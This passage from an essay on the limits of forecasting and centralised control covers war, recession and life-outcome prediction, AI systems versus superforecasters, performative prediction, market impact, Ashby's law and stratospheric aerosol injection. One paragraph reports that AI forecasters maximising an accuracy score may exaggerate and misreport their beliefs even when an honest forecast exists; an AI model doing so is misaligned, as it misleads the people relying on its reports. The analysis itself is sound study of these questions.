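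Recent deaths are usually the best guide to future ones, but forecasts can rely on them too much. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, where the VIEWS forecast looked like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, while a rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted this for 8. The actual number of such squares was 7. This one example proves little about either model, and the totals don't show whether the models picked the right squares.

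New wars are much harder to forecast than continuing ones, largely because they are rare. Suppose that ten wars begin in every 1,000 country-years of peace. A model that correctly predicts eight of them, but also wrongly predicts war in a tenth of the other 990 cases, will produce 107 alarms, of which 99 are false. But if eight in ten ongoing wars continue into the next year, someone who always predicts that a war will continue will be right 80 per cent of the time.

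A country at peace has no recent deaths for a model to learn from. The economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh call this the hard problem of conflict prediction. They sorted more than four million newspaper articles by topic and found that changes in coverage gave some warning of conflict even in countries without recent violence. But news is a poor substitute for knowing what leaders intend. Governments hide their plans and bluff about their strength, and the political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that two sides that agreed on who would win could usually find a settlement both preferred to fighting.

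As in Vienna in July 1914, the people best placed to foresee Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 were those planning it. The American government warned of it publicly for weeks, mainly because its intelligence services had learned about Russian plans. A small group with access to other governments' secrets might therefore forecast some wars far better than VIEWS can, even with an ordinary model.

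### Recessions

Economists have a poor record of predicting recessions. In 2001 Prakash Loungani of the International Monetary Fund compared private forecasts with what happened in dozens of countries during the 1990s, and concluded that the record of failure was "virtually unblemished". He repeated the comparison with Zidong An and João Tovar Jalles in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (2018), which covers 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 cases, and in April of the year before, the average private forecast had shown a fall in only five of them.

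Forecasters usually noticed trouble as a recession approached, but they greatly underestimated its depth until the year was almost over. Official forecasts were nearly identical to private ones and just as poor. Changes in interest rates can take a year or more to have their full effect, so a central bank would most need the forecast from the previous April.

Several things could explain the failure. Economic figures arrive late, and statisticians later revise them. The committee that dates American recessions announced only in December 2008 that one had begun a year earlier. Forecasters also change their minds slowly, and Loungani and his co-authors found that they missed strong booms too. Some causes, such as a pandemic, may not have existed when the forecasters made their predictions.

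Better statistical methods have improved economic forecasts a little. In *How Is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2022), Philippe Goulet Coulombe and colleagues found that models gained most from being able to represent nonlinear relationships, such as when a second rise in interest rates does more damage than the first. The gains were largest in periods of uncertainty and financial stress, when forecasts matter most. However, a smaller average error in these periods does not mean that the models can predict a recession.

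Newer AI systems' forecasting can be tested fairly only with questions about the future, because the systems may have memorized the past. *The Memorization Problem* (2025), by Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu, showed that large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can recall exact economic figures from the period their training data cover. A model asked to "forecast" the recession of 2008 may be repeating what it learned in training.

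### Individual lives

Dubarle's governing machine was to use the average psychology of a population, but a ruler might also want to know what a particular person will do. The Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, is the best-known test of how well anyone can predict individual lives. It used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. Researchers received almost 13,000 pieces of information about each family, from the child's birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades, material hardship in the household and eviction.

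The organisers gave the teams the true outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for testing. They scored each set of predictions with a version of R², which is 0 for guessing the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used advanced machine learning. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means a typical error only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average. A simple model using four pieces of information chosen by an expert did almost as well as the winners.

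The study had only a few thousand families, so more data might have helped. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Germans Savcisens and colleagues (2024) trained a model called life2vec on official records of about six million people in Denmark. It treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a new job or a diagnosis, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. In a group of people aged 35 to 65, half of whom had died within the following four years, it classified about 78 per cent correctly. That is well above chance, but few people of that age die in any four-year period. If the model were applied to the whole population, most of the people it flagged as likely to die would survive, just as most alarms about new wars are false.

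Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the American families to learn why their outcomes were hard to predict. They concluded in 2024 that unpredictability should be expected in many such tasks, even with complex algorithms and large datasets, partly because important events happen after the last survey. Outcomes for groups may still be predictable. An insurer can estimate quite accurately how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones, and some researchers now use language models to simulate the answers of whole survey samples.

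### AI forecasters and the best humans

Language models can also put a probability on almost any question about the future. The main test comparing their forecasts with people's is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs on a continuing basis. The people are superforecasters, who have the best records in earlier forecasting competitions. The test uses the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Giving 80 per cent to an event that happens scores 0.04, and always answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

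In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the human lead at 0.017 and projected that it would vanish in November 2026. It may have vanished sooner, because in July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that luck alone would often produce such a difference between equally good forecasters. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind it was about 0.15, which makes a real human lead more plausible.

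The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute accepts that its estimate grows less reliable with time and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (spring 2026) reports that superforecasters still led by 0.039 to 0.059 on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

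ForecastBench gives entrants the market price on market questions, so a system can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 entrants had reliably beaten the price by 11 August, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Matching the price therefore does not show that an AI system knows much that the market does not.

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In February, Metaculus (2026), which runs the competition, had projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Cup result does not show that this has already happened, because the Cup is a different comparison. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the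 Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen describes such results as closer to exhibition matches than strict contests. He thinks the systems' main advantage is speed, since one can do in half an hour research that would take him a week.

Someone who wants to steer events most needs answers to conditional questions, such as what would happen to unemployment if the government cut a tax. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones about a year ago, and that experts still think they trail the best superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Governments often cut taxes when a slump is already coming, so unemployment may tend to rise after tax cuts even when the cuts keep it lower than it would otherwise have been. Someone who relied on this pattern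 to reduce unemployment would wrongly avoid cutting taxes.

### Data, computing and the system itself

Computing power is probably the least important limit on weather forecasts today. Learned models already need little of it to run, and Wang, Li and Wang (2026) note in *TaiJi* that making individual models larger brings diminishing returns. Computing power matters more for forecasts on general questions, where larger language models have brought much of the recent progress.

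Data are a tighter limit on forecasts of war and the economy. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1945, and nobody can rerun history to produce more. Still, people have previously overestimated how much data forecasting needs. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past records would take 10^30 years of data, but about 40 years turned out to be enough for a useful forecast. Some of the missing data already exist in private messages, bank accounts and military plans. A group that could read them would have an advantage that no forecaster using public data could match.

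Limits on prediction that come from the system itself apply to everyone. Even with perfect equations, a superintelligence would make weather forecasts whose errors grew over time, because it could never measure the starting state perfectly. Human behavior is harder to predict in one respect, because people can react to a forecast. Nobody has measured anything as clear as an error-doubling time for wars or recessions. The five successful forecasts in 153 recessions could therefore reflect poor data, which a well-informed group might overcome, or a limit that it would share with everyone else.

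## Why a forecast about people can change what they do

Wiener thought physicists had one great advantage over soldiers and detectives. Nature may be very hard to understand, but it does not change how it behaves to defeat the scientist studying it. He made a partial exception for living things, since a germ may mutate just as doctors seem to have beaten the disease.

People are a much larger exception. Wiener described two people who try to communicate while an opponent tries to jam their messages. Both sides bluff, and each changes its technique once the other has worked it out, so a good forecast of such an opponent may stop being accurate as soon as someone uses it. Most people whom a government or company wants to forecast are not trying to deceive it, but they act on what they know, which may include the forecast. Researchers call a prediction performative if people act on it and thereby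 change the outcome it predicts.

### Dubarle's two conditions

Dubarle's example of such a reaction was the American presidential election of November 1948, held a few weeks before his article appeared. The Gallup Poll had forecast a win for Thomas Dewey, but Harry Truman won. This is not a very good example, because the forecast might have failed even if no voter had read it. Gallup had stopped interviewing voters well before election day, and its way of choosing them had faults.

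Dubarle thought that forecasts of people could stay stable only if a skilled player exploited people who were unaware of the game, perhaps after finding a way to dull their awareness, or if people willingly left their decisions to a few.

Traffic shows how each condition works. Suppose that 1,000 drivers choose every morning between two equally good roads, and a radio station announces that the north road will be almost empty. If everyone hears this, many drivers will take the north road and fill it, but if only a handful hear it, the road will stay almost empty and the forecast will come true. A forecast could also come true if all the drivers let one navigation app choose their road. The app could send 500 drivers each way and predict the traffic on both roads exactly, because it would be predicting the result of its own instructions.

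Under either condition, people have already lost some control over the outcome, whether or not they know it. If Dubarle was right that reliable forecasts require one of these conditions, a group would need a good deal of power over people before it could reliably forecast what they would do. But he gave no proof, and within six years three social scientists had described another way to make such forecasts.

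### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to buy, sell or invest differently and so change the outcome. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains the reply that came in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect events, from public ones, which may. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election polls the same year. All three concluded that a published forecast can in principle come true if it already accounts for how people will react to it.

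At least one forecast will match the outcome it produces if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, without jumps. On a square graph, the possible forecasts, from 0 to 100 per cent, run along the bottom and the possible outcomes run up the side. A line from the left edge to the right edge shows which outcome each forecast would produce. If the line has no breaks, it has to meet the diagonal from bottom left to top right somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

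For example, suppose that a candidate's share of the vote, V, depends on the published forecast, p:

V = 0.30 + 0.4p

Each extra point in the forecast adds 0.4 of a point to the candidate's result, perhaps because some voters like to back a winner. A forecast of 0.50 comes true, since 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.50. A pollster who does not know the formula can still find this forecast over a series of similar elections by publishing each result as the next forecast. If he starts from 0.60, the results are 0.54, 0.516, 0.506 and so on, approaching 0.50.

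Now suppose that voters turn strongly against the favourite:

V = 1.25 − 1.5p

A forecast of 0.50 would still come true. But if a pollster forecasts 0.52, the result is 0.47. If he publishes 0.47 as his next forecast, the result is 0.545, and his error keeps growing. Wiener described the same fault in systems that aim guns. If the system pushes a lagging gun too hard, the gun swings past its target, and each correction may be larger than the last. Pushing less hard fixes this. Similarly, if the pollster moves only 40 per cent of the way from his last forecast to the last result, he goes from 0.52 to 0.50 in one step.

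Pollsters do not know which of the two formulas is closer to the truth. *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* notes that researchers still dispute whether leaders tend to gain further ground or lose it. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, find evidence that voters who move towards the leader are using a mental shortcut, while those who move towards the trailing party are concerned about fairness. Both groups may vote in the same election, so their reactions could partly cancel out. A loss of 1.5 points for each extra point in the forecast would be an extraordinary reaction from voters, though perhaps not from drivers or traders.

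In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Simon's theorem cannot apply to discrete things such as choices. Strictly speaking, he is right, because votes come only in whole numbers. But if a million voters change their minds one at a time, the best forecast misses by about one vote. The objection is more serious if thousands of people watch for the same threshold and all switch when the forecast crosses it, because the outcome then jumps. Separately, Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

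A group that wants control has more to gain from forecasting when several different forecasts could each come true if people believed them. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it will fail and rush to withdraw their money. If they had heard that it was safe, it would have survived. Even without a very good model, a forecaster whom all the depositors trusted could choose the bank's fate while appearing only to predict it, because whichever outcome he announced would happen.

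### Performative prediction

Machine learning researchers largely ignored these problems until *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presented a theory in which the data can depend on the model. It gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and therefore charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's forecast may then look accurate partly because the bank acted on it.

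Developers usually deal with changes in behaviour by retraining, which means collecting new data and fitting the model again. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the behaviour that it produces gives back the same model. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far people's behaviour shifts when the model changes by a given amount. β measures how strongly a shift in behaviour changes the direction in which training pushes the model, and γ measures how sharply the prediction error rises as the model moves away from its best settings. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

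In the election examples, with squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition holds when each point in the forecast moves the vote by less than one point. It holds for a reaction of 0.4, which shrinks the pollster's error to 0.4 of its previous size each round, but not for a reaction of 1.5. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with no stable forecast, in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

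A forecast that stays correct once it is published can still have a larger average error than an exaggerated one. Suppose that the chance of an event is 70 per cent, plus a fifth of the amount by which the published forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is honest, because publishing it raises the chance to 75. A forecast of 83 per cent raises the chance only to about 77, but its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 against 0.188, because the event has become more certain. A forecaster who cared only about minimising this error would therefore exaggerate. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, a post about AI systems that forecast events, describes this as a general problem for systems that maximise their accuracy score, which may misreport their beliefs even when an honest forecast is available.

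Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conclude that a forecaster can predict people well either by learning how they behave now or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They use the term "performative power" for how far a company can steer people this way.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can always be calibrated, even if a small change in the forecast can cause a sudden change in how people react. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the events to which he gives a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent happen, and likewise for other percentages. The method treats people's reactions as the moves of an opponent, corrects the forecasting rule after each round, and then picks at random among all the rules it has used. This answers Morgenstern's objection, but calibrated forecasts may still be useless. If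 the chance of each event becomes whatever the forecaster announces, he can always announce 50 per cent and be perfectly calibrated, yet his forecasts don't help anyone tell which events will happen. If he announced only 0 or 100 per cent, he would be right every time, because his forecasts would decide what happened.

The original theory assumes that people react to a given model in the same way every time. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the reaction also depend on the population's current situation. In their version of the theory, some groups can learn about a new model, and find the resources to respond, faster than others. People who adapt slowly would then spend longer under a model to which others had already adjusted. The paper gives conditions under which retraining still leads to a stable model. Other extensions of the theory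 cover people who lose trust after bad forecasts. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, a 2026 paper, reports similar stability results for language models.

A model can also become more accurate because professionals change their behavior when they use it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites research by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo on the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. As traders used the formula, market prices moved closer to it. Prices matched it less closely after the stock market crash of October 1987, when traders began to charge more for protection against another crash. The formula had shaped the market for years, but it did not give anyone lasting control over it.

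### The Lucas critique

Governments face the same problem when they use past data to choose a policy. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in the data may disappear once a government tries to exploit it, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. Perdomo regards this as the same problem that Morgenstern and Simon discussed, although here people react to a policy and may never see a forecast.

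Suppose that unemployment is 6 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and half a point lower for every point of unexpected inflation. If people expect inflation of 2 per cent and it turns out to be 4, unemployment falls to 5 per cent. A government relying on a model trained on data from such years might try to keep unemployment down by holding inflation at 4 per cent. But workers and firms would come to expect 4 per cent and would set wages and prices to match. Unemployment would return to 6 per cent, with inflation still at 4. In the 1970s, many Western countries had both high inflation and high unemployment, though sharp rises in oil prices were also to blame.

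More data from before the new policy would not help this government, and a superintelligence that had learned only from such data could make the same mistake. Lucas did not conclude that governments are powerless. He wanted economists to model how people make decisions, so that they could work out how those decisions would change under a new policy. An AI system that simulated people's expectations well might do this better than current economic models. The government still could not count on gains that depended on repeatedly surprising the same people.

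### Keeping the forecast secret

A group could try to avoid these reactions by keeping its forecast secret, but this works only until it acts on the forecast. In the bank example, the interest rate affects the applicant even if he never sees the prediction. Anyone who watches the group's actions may also be able to infer what it expects.

During the Second World War, the British could read many German messages that gave the routes of supply ships in the Mediterranean. If they had simply sunk the ships, the Germans might have guessed why and changed their codes. The British therefore often sent an aircraft over a convoy before attacking it, so the Germans would think the aircraft had found it. This protected the secret, but it took time and aircraft, and it ruled out attacks that the British couldn't explain this way.

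In financial markets, traders can measure the cost of acting on a secret quite precisely. When a trader buys a large number of shares, he pushes up the price that he has to pay. Studies of many markets have found that this cost grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. Suppose that a share will rise by a fraction α that only one trader has foreseen. Let σ be the share's usual daily movement, M the value that all traders buy and sell in a day, and Q the size of the trader's order. If the average cost is σ√(Q/M), his profit is

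Q × (α − σ√(Q/M))

and it is largest when

Q = M(2α/3σ)²

With α = 1 per cent and σ = 2 per cent, the most profitable order is one-ninth of daily volume, or $100 million if the day's trading is worth $900 million. The trader's forecast is worth $1 million on that order, but moving the price costs him about $667,000, so he keeps a third of it. At $225 million his profit is zero, and on any larger order he loses money even though his forecast is correct.

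The formula also shows why traders pay so much for better models. At the best order size, profit rises with the cube of α, so a trader who foresees a 2 per cent rise instead of a 1 per cent rise makes eight times as much. But he would have to trade four-ninths of the day's volume to do this. Other traders would probably notice an order that large, and the square-root rule may not hold for it.

Competition reduces the advantage further. In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that market prices cannot reflect all available information. If they did, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices could not come to reflect it. Prices must therefore stay wrong by enough to cover the cost of research. If AI made research cheaper for everybody, more traders would do it, and each would gain less from it. A group with sole use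 of a much better model would be in a stronger position, because too few traders could match its research to compete away its profits.

The effect of making a forecast public is easier to measure. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 signals that academics had found to predict the returns on American shares. After the original data ended but before publication, the returns from trading on these signals were 26 per cent lower than in the original studies, and after publication they were 58 per cent lower. Some of the original findings were probably flukes, which may explain the earlier drop, but the further fall after publication suggests that traders read the papers and used them. Heiko Jacobs and Sebastian Müller later looked at 39 national markets and found a reliable decline after publication only in the United States. Publication may matter less where trading on a signal is expensive.

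Renaissance Technologies, an American investment firm, shows how much a group can earn by keeping its signals secret. Its Medallion fund earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market*. The firm paid out the fund's profits and kept it at around $10 billion in its later years, so nobody's investment compounded at that rate for the full thirty years. If $100 million had done so, it would have grown to about $400 trillion, several times the value of all the world's listed shares. Medallion's methods worked best on short-lived price movements, which a much larger fund would have erased by trading on them. The firm's biggest fund for outside investors held shares for longer and did far worse. In 2020 it lost about a fifth of its value, while Medallion reportedly gained 76 per cent.

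Medallion's total trading profits were more than $100 billion, which could buy a great deal of political influence. But that is about a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and earning it gave Renaissance no power to decide which way markets moved.

When a group openly tries to move a market, others may change the rules, as Dubarle expected. In 1979 the American brothers Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt bought a large part of the silver available for sale. The price rose from about $6 an ounce to nearly $50 in January 1980. The Hunts' plan depended on the exchanges' existing rules, but its success gave the exchanges a reason to change them. The exchanges limited how much silver anyone could hold and stopped new purchases, and by the end of March the price had fallen below $11.

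### Rivals who predict each other

Now suppose both sides have a model. An attacker chooses whether to strike in the north or the south, and a defender chooses which to guard. The attacker wants to strike the unguarded place, and the defender wants to guard the place attacked. If both models always predicted the other side's choice correctly, both sides would always succeed, which is impossible. So at least one model must sometimes be wrong, however good both are.

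The attacker can protect himself without any model by tossing a coin to decide where to strike. No defender can then guess right more than half of the time. But if he strikes north 60 per cent of the time, a defender who notices can be right 60 per cent of the time by always guarding the north. The defender's model therefore helps only to the extent that the attacker's choices follow a pattern.

People's choices often follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, two engineers at Bell Laboratories, built simple machines that played a guessing game of this kind and beat most of their human opponents. Wiener reported signs that Soviet planners were also exploiting human weaknesses. Western game theory assumed that each player would use the best available policy, but the Soviets seemed to also consider their opponents' psychological limits,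 especially how easily they grew tired. A machine that does not tire would have an advantage over a tired general even if it knew no more than he did.

Good play does not always require predicting the opponent. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. It won mainly by calculating a strategy that no opponent could exploit for long and fixing weaknesses in it overnight. Two equally good programs would roughly break even over many hands. Poker has fixed rules, which war and politics lack, so the win is stronger evidence that AI can calculate well than that it could govern well.

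Rivals with similar models may also harm each other unintentionally. In August 2007, several American investment funds that relied on statistical models lost large sums within a few days, while the market as a whole moved little. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one or more large funds had probably sold their holdings quickly. Other funds held many of the same shares because their models produced similar recommendations, and the sales pushed down the prices of those shares. The models captured how prices behaved but did not account for how many other funds were using the same signals.

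Whether such rivals reach a stable state depends on how strongly each one's actions affect the others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research by Adhyyan Narang and colleagues in which several competing models influence the same population. If all the models are repeatedly retrained, they reach a stable state under conditions much like those for a single model. In that state, no model can be improved by retraining it on the behaviour in its data, which is very different from one model directing the population.

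### When people cannot adapt

A better model is most useful when people cannot respond to it. They may be unaware of it, as Dubarle supposed, or they may know what is coming and have no alternative. In the story of Joseph, a farmer who learned of the plan only after the harvests had failed could not have grown grain to store. The manufacturer whom Dubarle's state drives to bankruptcy may understand every step and still have nobody else to sell to. Dubarle's list therefore needs a third condition, that people have no alternative. A group could bring this about by buying up the alternatives, and the forecast would then be reliable even if everyone had read it.

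People also adapt at different speeds. A share trader can respond to a new signal in a fraction of a second, while a miner whose industry is closing may need years to learn another trade. If a group can act, see the result and act again before the miner has retrained, it can treat his behaviour as nearly fixed. Its advantage in the share market would be much harder to keep.

Someone who can correct mistakes quickly may not need much of a forecast. Wiener explained that a gun with a feedback control hits its target whether the grease in its bearings is warm or frozen. The control measures how far the gun lags and adds a push, so nobody has to predict the state of the grease. An online service that can test a change on some users in the morning and withdraw it by evening is in a similar position. A central bank sees the results of its decisions far more slowly, so it depends more on its model,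 and the public has more time to adjust.

A better model still brings gains when people can adapt freely, as it has for investors in the Medallion hedge fund. But the gains shrink as the group uses the forecast on a larger scale, and steering a whole society would mean using it on the largest scale. A group that wanted to steer a society would have to rely less on surprise and more on methods that work even when everyone can see them.

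## Acting on the climate and the economy from one centre

Steering a society openly usually requires many means of influencing it. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated this principle as a law in 1956. It helps to explain why the climate would be hard to control precisely, and why nobody has yet run a whole economy well from one centre.

### Why one lever is seldom enough

Suppose a country has two regions, north and south, each either booming or in a slump, and the central bank sets one interest rate for both. The bank can steady both regions by raising the rate if both are booming, or by cutting it if both are in a slump. But if the north is booming while the south is in a slump, raising the rate steadies the north but worsens the southern slump, and cutting it steadies the south but overheats the north. Even with a better forecast, the bank would need another tool, such as a separate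 tax rate for each region, which would give it four combinations for the four possible situations.

Ashby called the number of different situations, or of different actions, their variety. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* writes his law as

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

where V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) the variety of the controller's responses, V(E) the variety of the outcomes that remain, and K whatever the system absorbs by itself. People usually measure variety in doublings. Four situations then have a variety of 2 and the bank's two rate changes have a variety of 1. If K is zero, the outcomes have a variety of at least 1, which means at least two different results, and the bank wanted only one of them. Ashby (1958), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, connected the law to a theorem of Claude Shannon's about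 how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

Because of K, a controller doesn't always need as many responses as there are disturbances, though people often state the law as if it did. A well-insulated house needs little adjustment of its heating, because the walls absorb most changes in the weather. Principia Cybernetica Web gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and escapes poisons.

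The number of levers a controller needs also depends on what it wants. A central bank that cared only about the north could manage with one interest rate. A ruler who wants only to stay in power and collect taxes needs far fewer levers than one who wants every factory to run well.

### Cooling the planet

Stratospheric aerosol injection is probably the most practical way to change the global climate deliberately within a few years. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or gases that form them, about 20 kilometres up, and the particles would reflect a small part of the incoming sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had the same effect and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. The particles eventually fall, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them for decades (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026, *From Particles to Policy*). Three of the paper's four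 authors work for Stardust, a company that hopes to sell this technology.

Wake Smith, a researcher at Yale, estimated in 2020 that this would cost about $18 billion a year for each degree Celsius of warming avoided. That is about 2 per cent of American military spending, and the Medallion fund's trading profits could have paid for it for more than five years. Dozens of governments and a few of the richest people in the world could afford it.

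Money alone would not let a small group cool the planet. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) find that cooling the world by one degree by the middle of the century would take a fleet of a hundred or more specialised aircraft. According to the Salata Institute's *New paper*, a summary of their work, only the United States and China could do this on a large scale over the objections of other countries. A billionaire would need airfields, which are always on some government's territory, and would have to prevent anyone from shooting down the aircraft. A small group could therefore cool the planet this way only if it controlled or persuaded a very powerful government, in which case it would already have a great deal of power.

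### What the particles cannot target

The operator of such a fleet could choose how much to release and at what height, latitude and time of year, but the winds would then determine where the particles went. Yahav and colleagues say that particles from different sources would blend within weeks. Nobody could use them to steer a particular storm, especially since nobody can forecast one more than a week or two ahead.

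In 2017 Ben Kravitz and colleagues simulated injections at four latitudes. By adjusting the amount at each, they could simultaneously control the average global temperature, the difference between the two hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. This is much better than having one control, but it is still only about three for nearly 200 countries. A tropical country worried about its monsoon and an Arctic country worried about melting permafrost would probably want different settings, and no setting would give every country the climate it wanted.

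Rainfall would be harder to control than temperature. The American policy group ACCF (2026) warns that injection could shift monsoons and affect the ozone layer. In 2013 Jim Haywood and colleagues found that large volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere had preceded three of the four driest summers between 1900 and 2010 in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. When they simulated injection in the northern hemisphere alone, the Sahel dried out. Somebody could therefore use the particles to do harm, but the drought would affect a whole belt of countries, and the operator could not spare its allies there.

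### Stopping, and other countries' responses

Yahav and colleagues say that if the injections stopped abruptly, their cooling effect would disappear within one to three years. Greenhouse gases would have kept building up while the injections continued. If the particles had been offsetting one degree of warming, the world would warm in a couple of years by roughly as much as it would in four decades at the recent rate.

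An operator could threaten to stop the injections. The Wire China (2022) reports that some security experts worry about states using geoengineering to blackmail rivals. But the operator's own country would warm as well, and others might take over the injections. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that the particles would last long enough for another country with suitable aircraft to restart the cooling before most of the warming arrived. If they are right, the threat would be serious only while nobody else had such aircraft, so the operator would have to keep a monopoly on them for decades.

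Other countries could also respond to the injections themselves by imposing sanctions, attacking the aircraft, or releasing gases that warm the planet to cancel the cooling. The most dangerous responses might be mistaken ones. ACCF points out that a government may not be able to tell a natural drought from one that somebody caused, which could lead to escalation. People blamed sunspots when the monsoon failed in 1877, but they would almost certainly blame a foreign cooling programme if one were running during a similar failure.

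Yahav and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this risk. Countries could measure how much sunlight the particle layer reflects, which is much easier than working out whether it caused a drought. Manufacturers could also put trace elements in the particles, so that anyone who collected samples could trace their source. This would make a programme very difficult to hide. It would also benefit a company that hopes to make the particles, and nobody has tried it on a large scale. Yahav and colleagues call deployment premature, and think it unlikely that one country acting alone could keep up political support for decades.

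### The companies that hope to do it

Stardust, an Israeli-American company, has raised $75 million since 2023. At Smith's price, that would pay for about a day and a half of cooling the Earth by one degree. *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* (Hiar, 2026) describes the company's plan to have aircraft release spheres of amorphous silica, half a thousandth of a millimetre across, about 18 kilometres up. Stardust published six papers on its technology in May 2026, before peer review. Its 2023 presentation to investors described full deployment as soon as 2035 and revenues of about $1.5 billion a year, though the company says this no longer reflects its thinking.

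The company's progress is hard to judge. According to E&E News' *Global cooling startup raises $60M to test sun-reflecting technology*, it planned tests inside a modified aircraft, which would draw in air from the stratosphere without releasing particles into it. SRM360's *Stardust*, a page in a database of experiments, lists the status, dates and location of the company's outdoor work as undisclosed. Shuchi Talati, who runs a non-profit concerned with solar geoengineering, told Hiar that a company should not set its own safety standards and then certify that it has met them. The other commercial venture, Make Sunsets in California, sells credits for releasing balloons of sulphur dioxide, but the amounts of gas are far too small to affect the climate.

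Even experiments too small to have a noticeable effect on the climate have attracted opposition. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes how Harvard researchers gave up a planned balloon flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups organised against it. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to stop an experiment with sea-salt particles. Analysts told Hiar that Stardust would probably need at least the tacit consent of both the United States and China, so the company seems more likely to become a contractor than to hold decisive power itself.

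### The debate about planning an economy

An economy offers far more ways to intervene than the stratosphere does. A state that owned every factory could set every price, wage and production target, so it would have a wide variety of possible responses but would have difficulty choosing among them.

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not choose sensibly how to use its resources. Suppose a builder can use either copper or plastic pipes. He compares their prices, which reflect what other people would pay for the copper and for the oil in the plastic. But if the state owns all the mines and refineries, nobody trades copper or oil, so neither has a market price. The planner knows how many tonnes of each he has but cannot tell which would be the greater loss to the rest of the economy. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig,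 2025) describes the long dispute that followed, now known as the socialist calculation debate.

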